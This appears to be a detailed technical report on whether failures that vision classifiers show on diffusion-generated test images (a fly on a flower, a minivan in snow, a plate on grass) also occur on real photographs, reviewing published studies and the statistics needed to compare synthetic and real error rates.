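# Do failures found on diffusion-generated test images predict failures on real photographs?

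## What a synthetic stress test measures and what it would have to predict

A synthetic stress test checks a vision model on computer-generated pictures of a situation that photographs seldom show, such as a bench in a swimming pool. The tester describes the situation in a sentence, uses a text-to-image generator to make as many pictures of it as needed, and counts how many the model gets wrong. Researchers began doing this around 2022 with generators such as DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The method saves them from having to find or stage the scene and photograph it. But people will mostly use the model on photographs, so the error count matters only as far as it predicts mistakes on photographs, and "predicts" can mean several things.

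### Image classifiers and their error rates

An image classifier scores every label in a fixed list for a given image and outputs the label with the highest score. To measure how often it errs, testers run it on labelled images that were not used in its training and divide the number of wrong answers by the number of images. That fraction estimates the error rate, the chance of a wrong answer on a new image of the same kind. The same classifier has different error rates on different kinds of images, such as holiday snaps and security footage.

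Most of the tests use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines. Each has a single label, and paid crowd workers confirmed that it showed the labelled object.

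ResNets and vision transformers come up repeatedly in this report. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a network that passes small learned filters over the image. It also has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50 has 50 layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

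*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training maps images and texts into a shared space, where an image and its own text are close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a written phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a plate", and picks the closest. The list of classes isn't fixed, because it can be changed by changing the phrases.

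### Why rare contexts are hard to photograph in number

Fifty photographs per class give an imprecise estimate of a classifier's error rate. If the true rate for a class is 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. If one of the 50 photographs shows the object in the context of interest (the background, weather, lighting, texture or material that the tester wants to vary), the estimated error rate for that context must be either 0% or 100%.

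Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, give two reasons for the shortage. Photo collections usually lack notes on context, so a tester cannot look up the snowy ones. Even with perfect notes, a finite collection may contain no example of a rare combination. For the single class "minivan", they varied viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Fifty photographs of each would come to 936,000, nearly three quarters of the size of the whole ImageNet training set. Even with generated images, they tried only 1,230 of the combinations, chosen so that every possible trio of values appeared at least once.

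A tester could also take the photographs. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, note that this gives the most control over what the images contain, but it is slow and expensive, and may be impossible for a subject like a polar bear. Searching the web is quicker, but it only works if someone has already taken and posted the picture, which generating an image does not require.

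### From a prompt to an error count

The test images come from diffusion models, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pair of opposite processes. The forward process gradually adds noise to real images until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse it. To make a new image, the program starts from random noise, estimates which part to remove, and removes some of it. It repeats this, often a few dozen times, until an image emerges.

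A text encoder, often CLIP's, turns the prompt into vectors. At each step, the network combines these with its working image through cross-attention layers, which steers the removal of noise towards a picture that fits the words. Stable Diffusion, the generator in many of these tests, follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It removes noise from a compressed version of the image, then expands the result into pixels. Changing the starting noise changes the picture, so one prompt can produce an unlimited supply of images. The process does not guarantee that the finished picture shows what the prompt asked for.

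A basic test runs as follows:

1. Choose a class and a context, say a fly on a flower.
2. Write two prompts, one naming only the class and one adding the context. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)." and then the same words followed by "it is on a flower."
3. Generate a set of images from each prompt.
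4. Run the classifier on both sets.
5. Count the answers that differ from the class named in the prompt.

In step 2, "realistic photograph" keeps out drawings, and the bracket specifies which sense of "fly" the generator should depict. Step 5 saves labor because the prompt supplies the label, so no person has to look at the pictures. But if the generator leaves out the fly, a classifier that correctly labels the picture a flower is marked wrong. Vendrow and colleagues therefore add a check between steps 3 and 4, in which CLIP compares each picture with one phrase for the object and another for the context, and they discard pictures that score too low on either.

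Testers also differ in how they measure failure. Wiles and colleagues ignore confusions between closely related classes in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its classes. Metzen and colleagues rank contexts by one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, rather than by the number of wrong answers. They use the median over 16 images so that a few faulty pictures cannot dominate. Both choices are reasonable, but anyone comparing synthetic images with photographs has to apply the same rule to both.

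### Error rate and accuracy drop

The real error rate R(y, z) is the chance that the classifier gives a wrong answer on a photograph of class y in context z. The synthetic error rate S(y, z) is the same chance for a generated image of class y in context z. R(y) and S(y) are the corresponding rates on ordinary images of class y, with no context specified. Testers want to know R(y, z), but they measure S(y, z) because they cannot sample the photographs. Wiles and colleagues say explicitly that they use the generator in place of a distribution they cannot access.

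A high error rate in a context does not yet implicate the context, since the class may be hard everywhere. Wiles and colleagues accordingly look for contexts in which the error rate exceeds the rate for the class as a whole. The size of that excess is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on ordinary images minus accuracy in the context, with both figures from the same source:

- real accuracy drop = R(y, z) − R(y)
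- synthetic accuracy drop = S(y, z) − S(y)

Both sets of images in a comparison should come from the same source, because subtracting accuracy on generated beach scenes from accuracy on ordinary photographs would mix the effect of the beach with the effect of the generator. Vendrow and colleagues compare images generated in a context with images of the same classes generated from a plain prompt.

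Agreement on one of these measures does not guarantee agreement on the other. In the invented figures below, generated chairs are easier than photographed ones, perhaps because the generated chairs appear whole and alone in the middle of the frame.

| Context (invented) | Source | Error, ordinary images | Error in context | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair on a beach | Photographs | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
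| Chair on a beach | Generated | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| Chair in snow | Photographs | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Chair in snow | Generated | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

For beach images, the synthetic and real accuracy drops are identical, but the synthetic error rate is 15 points lower than the real one. For snow images, the error rates are identical, but the synthetic drop is 2.5 times the real one. A tester who compares only error rates would therefore call the snow test accurate, while one who compares only drops would say it overstates how much snow reduces the model's accuracy.

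The synthetic and real drops agree whenever the generator shifts the error rate by the same number of points with and without the context, however large the shift. Let b(y, z) = S(y, z) − R(y, z) be the generator's bias in the context, and b(y) = S(y) − R(y) its bias on ordinary images. The synthetic drop minus the real drop is then b(y, z) − b(y). For the chairs, b(y) is −15 points. The bias is also −15 points on the beach, so the two drops agree there, but it is zero in snow, so the synthetic drop is 15 points too large. Nothing ensures that the biases cancel in practice, and they would not if a generator drew good chairs but poor snow.

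On the beach, the error rate rises 1.75-fold for photographed chairs and fourfold for generated ones, even though accuracy drops by exactly the same amount for both. A statement that some context makes errors "four times as likely" therefore needs to include the baseline error rate.

### Four things "predict" can mean

Robot engineers face the same problem when they test in simulation, and have been more careful than most to separate the claims. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) ran parallel navigation trials in a real space and a virtual copy of it, and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which tests robot-control models inside generated video, separately examines success rates, the ranking of the models, and whether particular unsafe behaviours recur on hardware. For image classifiers, four claims should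 be kept separate.

The most modest claim is that the failure also occurs on photographs. A few dozen photographs of the class in the context being tested, compared with ordinary photographs of the class, can support this claim but are much less useful for refuting it. If the true error rate on such photographs is 5%, the model will make no errors on a set of 30 about one time in five.

Testing whether the failure occurs at the same rate on real photographs requires a large, fair sample, collected without regard to how the classifier answers. Estimating an error rate near 30% to within 5 points takes roughly 320 photographs. A small sample can make the synthetic test look more accurate than it is. With 30 photographs and a measured error rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 16 points either way, so a synthetic rate of 15% or 45% would still look like a match.

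**The contexts rank in the same order of difficulty on synthetic and real images.** This is all a tester needs to know to decide whether to collect more training images of snow or of beaches. Checking it requires photographs of the same classes in each of several contexts, because otherwise a context can look hard only because it contains harder classes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses a measure that also applies here. For each model, it scales the conditions from 0 for the least damaging to 1 for the most damaging, then compares the simulated results with the real ones. Contexts of similar difficulty are still hard to rank. A tester would need about 4,000 photographs of each to distinguish two contexts with error rates near 30% that differ by 2 percentage points.

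**The models come out in the same order of robustness.** This matters when choosing between classifiers, and testing it requires running many models on the same photographs and the same generated images. Sharing the images helps because a hard image is often hard for every model, so it affects their order less than their failure rates. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. It treats all swaps of neighbours alike, so *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* adds a measure that weights each mistake by the real gap between the two models. Swapping models with real accuracies of 80% and 78% gives a penalty of 0.02, while swapping models at 80% and 50% gives 0.30. The final score is the average of each model's largest penalty.

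If synthetic and real error rates were equal for every model in every context, the synthetic test would also rank the models and contexts correctly. But correct rankings don't imply equal error rates. If every synthetic error rate were exactly half the real one, all the rates would be wrong, but both rankings would be correct. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between synthetic and real scores would also be perfect, because it measures how closely the points fit a straight line, not whether the scores are equal.

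### What makes a photograph a match

All four comparisons require photographs that match the generated images in more than class and context. Vendrow and colleagues call an unintended difference that accompanies the intended one a "confounding shift". The type of object must match. ImageNet splits dogs into 120 breeds, and its plates usually have food on them, so a prompt for "a dog" or "a plate" may not produce the same kind of object. Pose and framing must match too. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the object in an average ImageNet class fills about 36% of the picture, and a generator that fills the frame with the object makes it easier to classify. Blur, exposure and compression from the camera must also match, as must the resizing applied to each image before classification.

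Labels can be ambiguous. "Walking stick" can mean a cane or an insect, and a photograph of a crayfish in a net has two defensible labels when the scoring allows only one. Metzen and colleagues use only contexts in which the class should stay unambiguous, but they still list three ways a generated image can fail: it can lack the object, lack the context, or look like nothing a camera would record. The photographs need the same inspection, since a web search for a chair in snow also returns chairs beside snow. Selection can also make the generated images and photographs less comparable. If someone has removed the easy images from one set, its error rate partly reflects that removal.

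All this applies to both the ordinary images and those in the tested context, because the accuracy drop depends on both. It is also unsettled which photographs should count as real. Vendrow and colleagues aim for images that could have come from ImageNet, but a carmaker would want images from its own cameras, and R(y, z) might well be different for those.

Matching can also go too far. In deep water, little more than a dog's head is visible, so a tester who keeps only photographs showing the whole dog, to match the generated ones, removes part of the water's effect on the photographs. It is up to the tester to decide, preferably before seeing the error rates, whether a hidden body is a confounding shift or part of the context "in the water".

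## Generated failures checked against photographs found on the web

The quickest way to check a failure found on generated images is to search the web for photographs of the same scene. Two early teams did this, Wiles and colleagues with 30 photographs per search query at first, and Metzen and colleagues with 16 in all. In these small checks, the failures occurred more often on the photographs than on the generated images. But both teams relied on search tools to choose the photographs, and a larger check by Wiles and colleagues gave mixed results.

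### How the search arrived at a fly on a flower

Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose three classes at random and picked a wrong answer to look for in each: snow leopard for Persian cats, bee for flies, and chainlink fence for crayfish. The Imagen generator first made pictures from a plain prompt until the classifier had given the chosen wrong answer 20 times. Flamingo, a captioning model, then described the misclassified pictures in short sentences, such as "it is on a yellow flower" and "the background is green".

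Each sentence is a guess about what caused the error. To test it, the program adds the sentence to the plain prompt, generates new pictures and measures the error rate again. It also tries dropping adjectives, which is how "yellow flower" became "flower". The search produced these rates:

| Class and context | Wrong answer | Rate, plain prompt | Rate, with context | All errors, plain | All errors, with context |
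|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| Fly on a flower | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 0.48% | 4.11% |
| Crayfish in a net | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% | 0.93% | 6.31% |

The flower makes the bee error about 500 times as likely, mainly because the error almost never happens without it. It took about 1.4 million Imagen images of plain flies to get 20 bee errors, but only about 2,800 images of flies on flowers. At the plain rate, a tester would need some 70,000 photographs of flies to expect a single bee error, so nobody can check the 500-fold figure on photographs. The 0.72% error rate for flies on flowers is easier to check, though a tester would still expect only about one error in 140 photographs.

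The search can only find contexts that already appear among the misclassified pictures. It missed snow because Imagen rarely puts snow behind a Persian cat unless the prompt mentions it. When the prompt described the cat walking in snow, 0.016% of the pictures were misclassified as snow leopards, five times the rate for the green background, and the total error rate reached 8.15%.

### Thirty photographs per query

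To test whether the failures were specific to Imagen, Wiles and colleagues made 30 images per prompt with each of two other generators. They also collected 30 images from Google Image Search for each of the queries "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", requiring that each image contain the right object. The p-values below come from a two-sided Fisher's exact test and are the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the context made no difference.

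| Source | Context | Error counted | Plain, out of 30 | With context, out of 30 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Fly on a flower | Bee | 0 | 9 | 0.002 |
| DALL-E 2 | Crayfish in a net | Chainlink fence | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | Fly on a flower | Kind not stated | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | Crayfish in a net | Kind not stated | 4 | 16 | 0.002 |
| Google | Fly on a flower | Bee | 0 | 2 | 0.49 |
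| Google | Crayfish in a net | Chainlink fence | 0 | 4 | 0.11 |

Neither Google result is statistically significant on its own. With no errors on the 30 plain photographs, the p-value in each comparison would fall below 0.05 only with six or more errors on the photographs with the added object, so the check could only detect a failure that happens at least about a fifth of the time. Together, the results are moderate evidence that at least one of the failures is real, because all six errors fell on photographs with the flower or the net. That would happen about 1.4% of the time if the context made no difference (p ≈ 0.03, two-sided).

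The photographs are weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Two bee errors in 30 is 6.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 22%), and four fence errors in 30 is 13% (4% to 31%). The corresponding rates on Imagen's pictures, 0.72% and 1.73%, are each below the interval for that error, though only just for the fly. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the synthetic test understated how often these errors occur.

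A difference in scoring can't explain much of this gap. In the main search, Wiles and colleagues counted an error only when the correct label was missing from the classifier's three highest-scoring answers, and they don't say which rule they used for the Google images. But when they repeated the generated test counting only the top answer, they got failure rates of just 0.58% for the fly and 2.09% for the crayfish.

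The choice of photographs might affect whether failures on generated images also appear on real ones. Many of the flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, some of which closely resemble bees. An image search for "fly on flower" may return many hoverflies, while a generator may produce a housefly on a daisy. This difference in species is a confounding shift if the tester is interested only in the flower, but if the model has to identify insects in gardens, the generated images lack the hard cases.

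### A larger check with mixed results

Wiles and colleagues also ran the search on 36 other pairs of a class and a wrong answer. For each prompt, they downloaded the first 100 images that Google returned and classified them with five ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points. On the photographs, the wrong answer in question turned up for only six of the 36 pairs. Four of those six are shown here, with the rate for the plain prompt followed by the rate with the context:

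| Class and context | Wrong answer | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | Hummingbird | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick | Agama | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse on a small island at the horizon | Submarine | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter with a flame | Candle | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

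In all four cases the context raises the error rate on photographs too. With the context, the error rate is lower on generated images than on photographs for the robin and the chameleon, but higher for the lighthouse and the lighter, by a factor of 16 for the lighter. The relative increase is larger on generated images in all four cases. Flying makes the hummingbird error about 2,300 times as likely on generated robins but only 9 times as likely on photographed ones, mostly because the networks so rarely make that error on generated robins without the flying context. The spread that Wiles and colleagues give for each photographic rate only covers differences among the five networks. All five were tested on the same photographs, so a different set of 100 could shift the averages by more than that spread.

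For the other 30 pairs, the networks never made the same error on photographs, with or without the context. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs. That is a good explanation for a banana floating in the air, which the classifier called a toucan in only 0.047% of generated images. It doesn't explain the lack of errors for white, fluffy feather boas, which the classifier called Maltese dogs in 41.67% of generated images, or for white envelopes with a red dot, which it called ping-pong balls in 75%. Six of the 30 pairs had error rates of 12.5% or more on generated images, so at the same rates 100 photographs should produce a dozen or more errors. Finding none in 100 suggests a true rate below about 4%.

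Some of the error rates on generated images rest on very few pictures. The 41.67% rate would result from 5 errors in 12 images, and several others are also consistent with stopping after five errors. But even for 5 errors in 12, the 95% interval is 15% to 72%, so its lower end is still far above 4%. Either the generated images greatly overstated these failures, or the photographs did not show the context. The second explanation is plausible for the envelope, since a search engine may ignore the red dot and return ordinary envelopes, but less plausible for the feather boa, because white feather boas are common.

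### Were the ordinary generated images too easy?

Wiles and colleagues mention in a footnote that the classifier made far more errors on ImageNet's test photographs than on Imagen's plain pictures. The error rates were 16% versus 0.11% for Persian cats, 8% versus 0.48% for flies, and 18% versus 0.93% for crayfish. They suggest that the generator makes typical, conservative pictures of each class.

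The two sets of error rates may be scored differently. A generated image counts as an error only if the correct label is missing from the top three answers, while the footnote gives no rule for the ImageNet rates. If those count every wrong top answer, the scoring explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. For a typical ResNet-50 on ImageNet as a whole, accepting any of the top five answers instead of only the top one cuts the error rate from about 24% to 7%, a factor of between three and four, while the smallest of the three gaps is 17-fold. The ImageNet rates are also imprecise if they come from the usual 50 photographs per class, but the lower end of the interval for flies would still be about 2%, four times the generated rate.

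The classifier had higher error rates on plain images from the other generators than on Imagen's. It labelled only 18 of DALL-E 2's 30 plain flies correctly, which makes them much harder than ImageNet's flies. On Stable Diffusion's plain images, it made one error in 30 for flies and four in 30 for crayfish, close to the ImageNet rates. A low baseline error rate therefore depends on the generator and prompt, for reasons a later section explains. The baseline also matters for the accuracy drop. On Imagen's pictures, accuracy is 3.6 percentage points lower for flies on flowers than for plain flies, but Wiles and colleagues don't report the total error rate on their photographs of flies on flowers, so the drop on real photographs is unknown.

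### An orange minivan in a snowy forest

A combination of conditions can cause errors that none of them causes alone, so Metzen and colleagues combined several conditions in each prompt of their minivan search, PromptAttack. The prompt it found that most often led to a minivan being mistaken for a snowplow was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". A vision transformer classified 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows, but it consistently recognised the minivan when only one of the conditions changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest this is because snowplows are often orange and often photographed in snow, and a rear view doesn't show that the minivan has no plow.

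Other classifiers differed widely on this prompt. VGG16, an older convolutional network, classified 25% of the generated minivans as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. Both were given the same images, so ConvNeXt-B's success is indirect evidence that most of them showed a recognisable minivan.

Metzen and colleagues took the photographs from LAION-5B, a very large collection of captioned images from the web. They used CLIP to find the images closest to the prompt, then filtered them by hand and kept 16. ResNet-50 and VGG16 each classified eight of the 16 as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B classified six as snowplows.

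| Classifier | Snowplow errors, generated | Snowplow errors, photographs | 95% interval for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 25% to 75% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 6 of 16 (38%) | 15% to 65% |

For VGG16, the generated rate is at the edge of the interval, so the true rates on generated images and photographs could be about equal. ConvNeXt-B rarely made the mistake on generated images but made it on six of the 16 photographs. If its true error rate on photographs like these were 1%, the chance of six or more errors in 16 would be less than one in a million, so its two rates almost certainly differ.

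We can't determine from the photographs which classifier is more robust. The difference between eight errors and six is well within chance, and with so few images we could easily miss a real gap of 24 points, like the one on the generated images.

The team's method of collecting photographs could have raised the error rates. CLIP ranks images by how well they fit the whole phrase, so it may favour pictures that show a lot of snow and orange but little of the minivan. Some might show a van with a plow attached, or a vehicle that a person would hesitate to call a minivan. The hand filtering should have removed the worst of these, but Metzen and colleagues don't describe what they removed or why. Even so, many labels would have to be wrong for the results to be consistent with the 1% figure. If three of ConvNeXt-B's six errors were due to bad labels, removing those photographs would leave three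 errors in 13, or 23%, with an interval from 5% to 54%.

There are two other reasons to think the generated images understated this failure. Metzen and colleagues note that the misclassified pictures mix side and rear views, although the prompt asked for a rear view. If minivans are easier to recognise from the side, the generated set was easier than the scene it was meant to show. The search also picks the worst of 1,230 prompts as judged on generated images, so it tends to pick prompts for which the generator happens to exaggerate the problem. We would therefore expect a lower error rate on photographs, but the team found a higher one.

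The check doesn't include a set of ordinary minivan photographs from LAION-5B, so it can't measure an accuracy drop on real photographs to compare with the drop on synthetic images. It also covers only one of the failures that the search found, and Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that others could be false alarms if most of the images generated for a prompt don't show the requested class.

### Starting from failures on photographs

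Other researchers have started with a failure on real images and tried to reproduce it with a generator. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on a fifth of the training images, which left it with enough errors to study. For each class, they then fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the ResNet would get an image right from the image's CLIP embedding, which is its position in the space CLIP uses for both images and text.

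The linear classifier defines a direction in CLIP's space from easy images to hard ones. For cats, the hard end matched the caption "a photo of a white cat on the grass" and the easy end matched brown cats indoors. Accuracy was lower on the real test images nearest the hard captions than on those nearest the easy ones.

To generate matching pictures, Jain and colleagues took the embedding of a plain caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and rotated it slightly towards the hard or the easy end. They then passed the result to a diffusion model that accepts CLIP embeddings directly. With 100 images per class, the ResNet did worst on the hard pictures, better on the plain ones and best on the easy ones. This supports the predicted order, but they don't compare the size of the gap between hard and easy pictures with the gap on real images.

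Jain and colleagues also made 100 Stable Diffusion images per class from the hard captions and used them to retrain the last layer of the network. Accuracy on the real test images nearest those captions rose more than it did after retraining on plain generated images, while overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%. This is further evidence that the generated images shared something with the real hard cases that was useful for training. However, CLIP both defined the hard direction and chose the real images for the test, so the two sides of the comparison are not fully independent.

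*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) uses written tags instead of directions. A tagging model lists what each photograph contains, and a program searches for combinations of tags on which accuracy is much lower than for the class as a whole. The researchers counted a combination as a failure if it covered at least 30 photographs, accuracy dropped by at least 30 points, and every tag contributed to the drop. They found 132 failures on Living17, a set of 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes. For example, accuracy on apes was 86% overall but 42% when the tags were "black", "hang" and "branch".

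The team checked these failures on photographs that the search had not used. Accuracy on black apes hanging from branches was 41% on the new photographs, almost the same as before. About 86% of the 132 failures again showed a drop of at least 25 points. Across several datasets and settings, the correlation between the original drop and the new one ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. These figures are a useful standard for synthetic tests because they show how well one set of photographs predicts another from the same source, labeled by the same tagging model.

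Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on Living17 so that its pictures would resemble the dataset's photographs. In each class, they picked two failures at random, along with two combinations of tags on which the model had been 100% accurate. They left out butterflies and dogs, which the model almost always got right. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions, and the generator made 50 images for each caption. On average, the model was less accurate on images made from the failure captions than on the others.

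This test is fairly easy to pass. It contrasts groups with perfect accuracy on photographs with groups at least 30 points below their class average, so even a crude generator could get the direction of the difference right. With 50 images per caption, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The captions may also change the context. The tag "white" can come from the background, as Rezaei and colleagues point out, but a caption writer may apply it to the animal.

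Reproducing known failures also doesn't show how many generated failures are real, which a stress tester who starts from generated images needs to know. Suppose that a model fails on photographs in ten contexts, and generated images reproduce nine of those failures but also produce failures in 90 other contexts. Ten out of every eleven warnings are then false. The experiments by Jain and colleagues and by Rezaei and colleagues estimate how many real failures a generator can reproduce, whereas the web searches tried to measure how many generated failures are real.

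More recent work compares generated failures with real ones by appearance. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) presents RiskyDiff, a method for generating images that a chosen classifier is likely to get wrong. RiskyDiff produced higher error rates than competing methods on four datasets, including ImageNet. The paper also measures how close the generated images are to real images that the classifier had misclassified. It uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images as represented by a neural network. A low FID means that the sets are similar in that representation, but it does not establish that a particular context causes errors on photographs, or how often.

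This distance is only loosely tied to whether images are real. Wiles and colleagues had earlier measured a distance of 48.3 between one of their sets of generated failures and ImageNet's test images. The distance was 56.6 for ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, so the generated images were closer to ImageNet than these real photographs were.

### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

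The closest matching between virtual and real scenes comes from an older design that uses 3D graphics instead of diffusion models. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a system that places 3D models of objects in virtual scenes, changes their position or surroundings, and records when a classifier fails. They checked it in a real studio room with real objects. They had 3D models of both the room and the objects, and had made some of the object models with a scanner.

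A ResNet-18 classified rendered views of each object in the virtual room. For each object, the team picked five views that the network got right and five it got wrong. They then recreated these scenes in the real room and photographed them, using a phone app to line up the camera. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Guessing would have given 50%, since half of the chosen renderings were failures. Agreement was higher for a bowl, a mug and a sandal than for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, perhaps because reflections are hard to render.

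Another of the team's comparisons shows how much this matching matters. On a plain white background, the network recognised the rendered bowl 17.5% of the time and the rendered mug 13.4% of the time, compared with 84% and 42% for ImageNet photographs of those classes. Much of this difference probably came from which bowl or mug the network saw and from what angle, because bowls and mugs were among the objects for which renderings and photographs agreed best once the object and viewpoint were the same. A web search controls neither the object nor the angle, and a diffusion model provides no 3D scene that a tester could rebuild exactly.

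An agreement rate of 85% does not mean that the error rates are within 15% of each other. Let S be the error rate in simulation, f the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, and c the share of simulated successes that also succeed. Then:

real error rate = S × f + (1 − S) × (1 − c)

Leclerc and colleagues chose equal numbers of simulated failures and successes, so their 85% is the average of f, the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, and c, the share of simulated successes that also succeed. If both are 85%, a simulated error rate of 50% implies a real rate of 50%, but 10% implies 22%, and 1% implies nearly 16%. When errors are rare in simulation, most real errors come from scenes that the model got right in simulation.

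## Fitting the generator to the dataset: plates on grass

Leclerc and colleagues could match a rendered bowl to a photographed one because they had a 3D model of that bowl. A diffusion model offers no such control, but a tester can adjust it so that its pictures look more like a chosen set of photographs. Vendrow and colleagues did this for ImageNet in 2023. They call the result a dataset interface because it lets a tester request new images that resemble an existing dataset. They named the ImageNet version "ImageNet*". Their main example is a plate on grass. A ResNet-50 almost never recognised the plate in ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures, but usually did in ImageNet* pictures.

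### Learning one new word per class

A class name doesn't fully describe the objects in a dataset's photographs. When Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with ImageNet's class names, for some classes it generated a different type of object from the one in the photographs, such as another subspecies of wolf or arch bridges with different columns. A longer prompt could correct some of these differences, but the tester would have to notice and describe each one.

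Textual inversion finds the wording automatically. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed it so that people could generate pictures of their own belongings, such as a particular mug or teapot, from three to five photographs. The text encoder in a diffusion model begins by replacing each word of the prompt with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Textual inversion adds a made-up word, written S*, and searches for the vector that best helps the model reconstruct the photographs:

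1. Start with the vector of an ordinary word for the object, such as "cat".
2. Pick one of the photographs, compress it and add random noise.
3. Run the model on the noisy version with a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of S*", to get its estimate of the noise.
4. Change the vector slightly so that the estimate improves.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times.

In symbols, the search looks for

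v* = argmin_v E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖² ]

Here ε is the added noise, z_t is the compressed photograph with the noise of step t added, c(y) is the encoded prompt containing the vector v, and ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise. Textual inversion uses the same objective as ordinary diffusion training, but it freezes the model's weights and changes only v. The model keeps the rest of its vocabulary, so a tester can combine the new word with ordinary ones, as in "a photo of S* on the beach".

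Vendrow and colleagues applied the method to whole classes instead of single objects. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they took 3,000 steps to learn one vector from that class's training photographs. The vector has to capture what those photographs have in common, which can include more than the object itself, such as the food in photographs of plates.

Researchers disagree about how much detail one vector can hold. Gal and colleagues found that a single word could reproduce fine features of an object, while *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it often fails to, because the space of word vectors was not designed for this. Learned words bring generated images closer to ImageNet, but a gap remains. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues generated images of 100 random ImageNet classes, using either class names or learned words. The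 learned words reduced the Fréchet inception distance to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%.

### Grass or an empty plate

Vendrow and colleagues measured the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on four kinds of generated plates:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name, in the grass | 2% |
| Learned word, no context | 90% |
| Learned word, in the grass | 75% |
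| Learned word, empty plate | 6% |

Grass appears to do modest harm to the classifier's accuracy in the third row. It appears to do far more in the first because almost all of those plates were empty, a confounding shift that accounted for most of the errors. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion drew almost nothing but empty plates, even from the prompt "a photo of a plate". When Vendrow and colleagues used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell nearly as low as it had on the plain prompt's plates on grass.

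They don't give the number of images behind these percentages. If they used 50 per row, as they did for each class in their later benchmark, the 15-point drop from grass has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the real drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points. The effect of emptiness is far too large to be due to chance.

The plain prompt can overstate the error rate on grass and understate how much grass reduces accuracy. The ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of the plain prompt's plates on grass, compared with 25% of those made with the learned word. But the plain prompt's ordinary plates were nearly all empty too, and the ResNet-50 also did badly on those. Vendrow and colleagues don't report its exact accuracy on them. If it was 6%, as it was for the empty plates made with the learned word, grass reduced it by only 4 points, but it could not have fallen by more than 6.

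The plain prompt revealed a weakness with empty plates, rather than with plates on grass. A developer who responded by collecting photographs of picnic food on grass would not fix it. Which generator better predicts real accuracy also depends on where the classifier will be used. An accuracy of 75% is more plausible for photographs like ImageNet's, but accuracy might be closer to 2% for a robot that clears tables outdoors, where many plates are empty.

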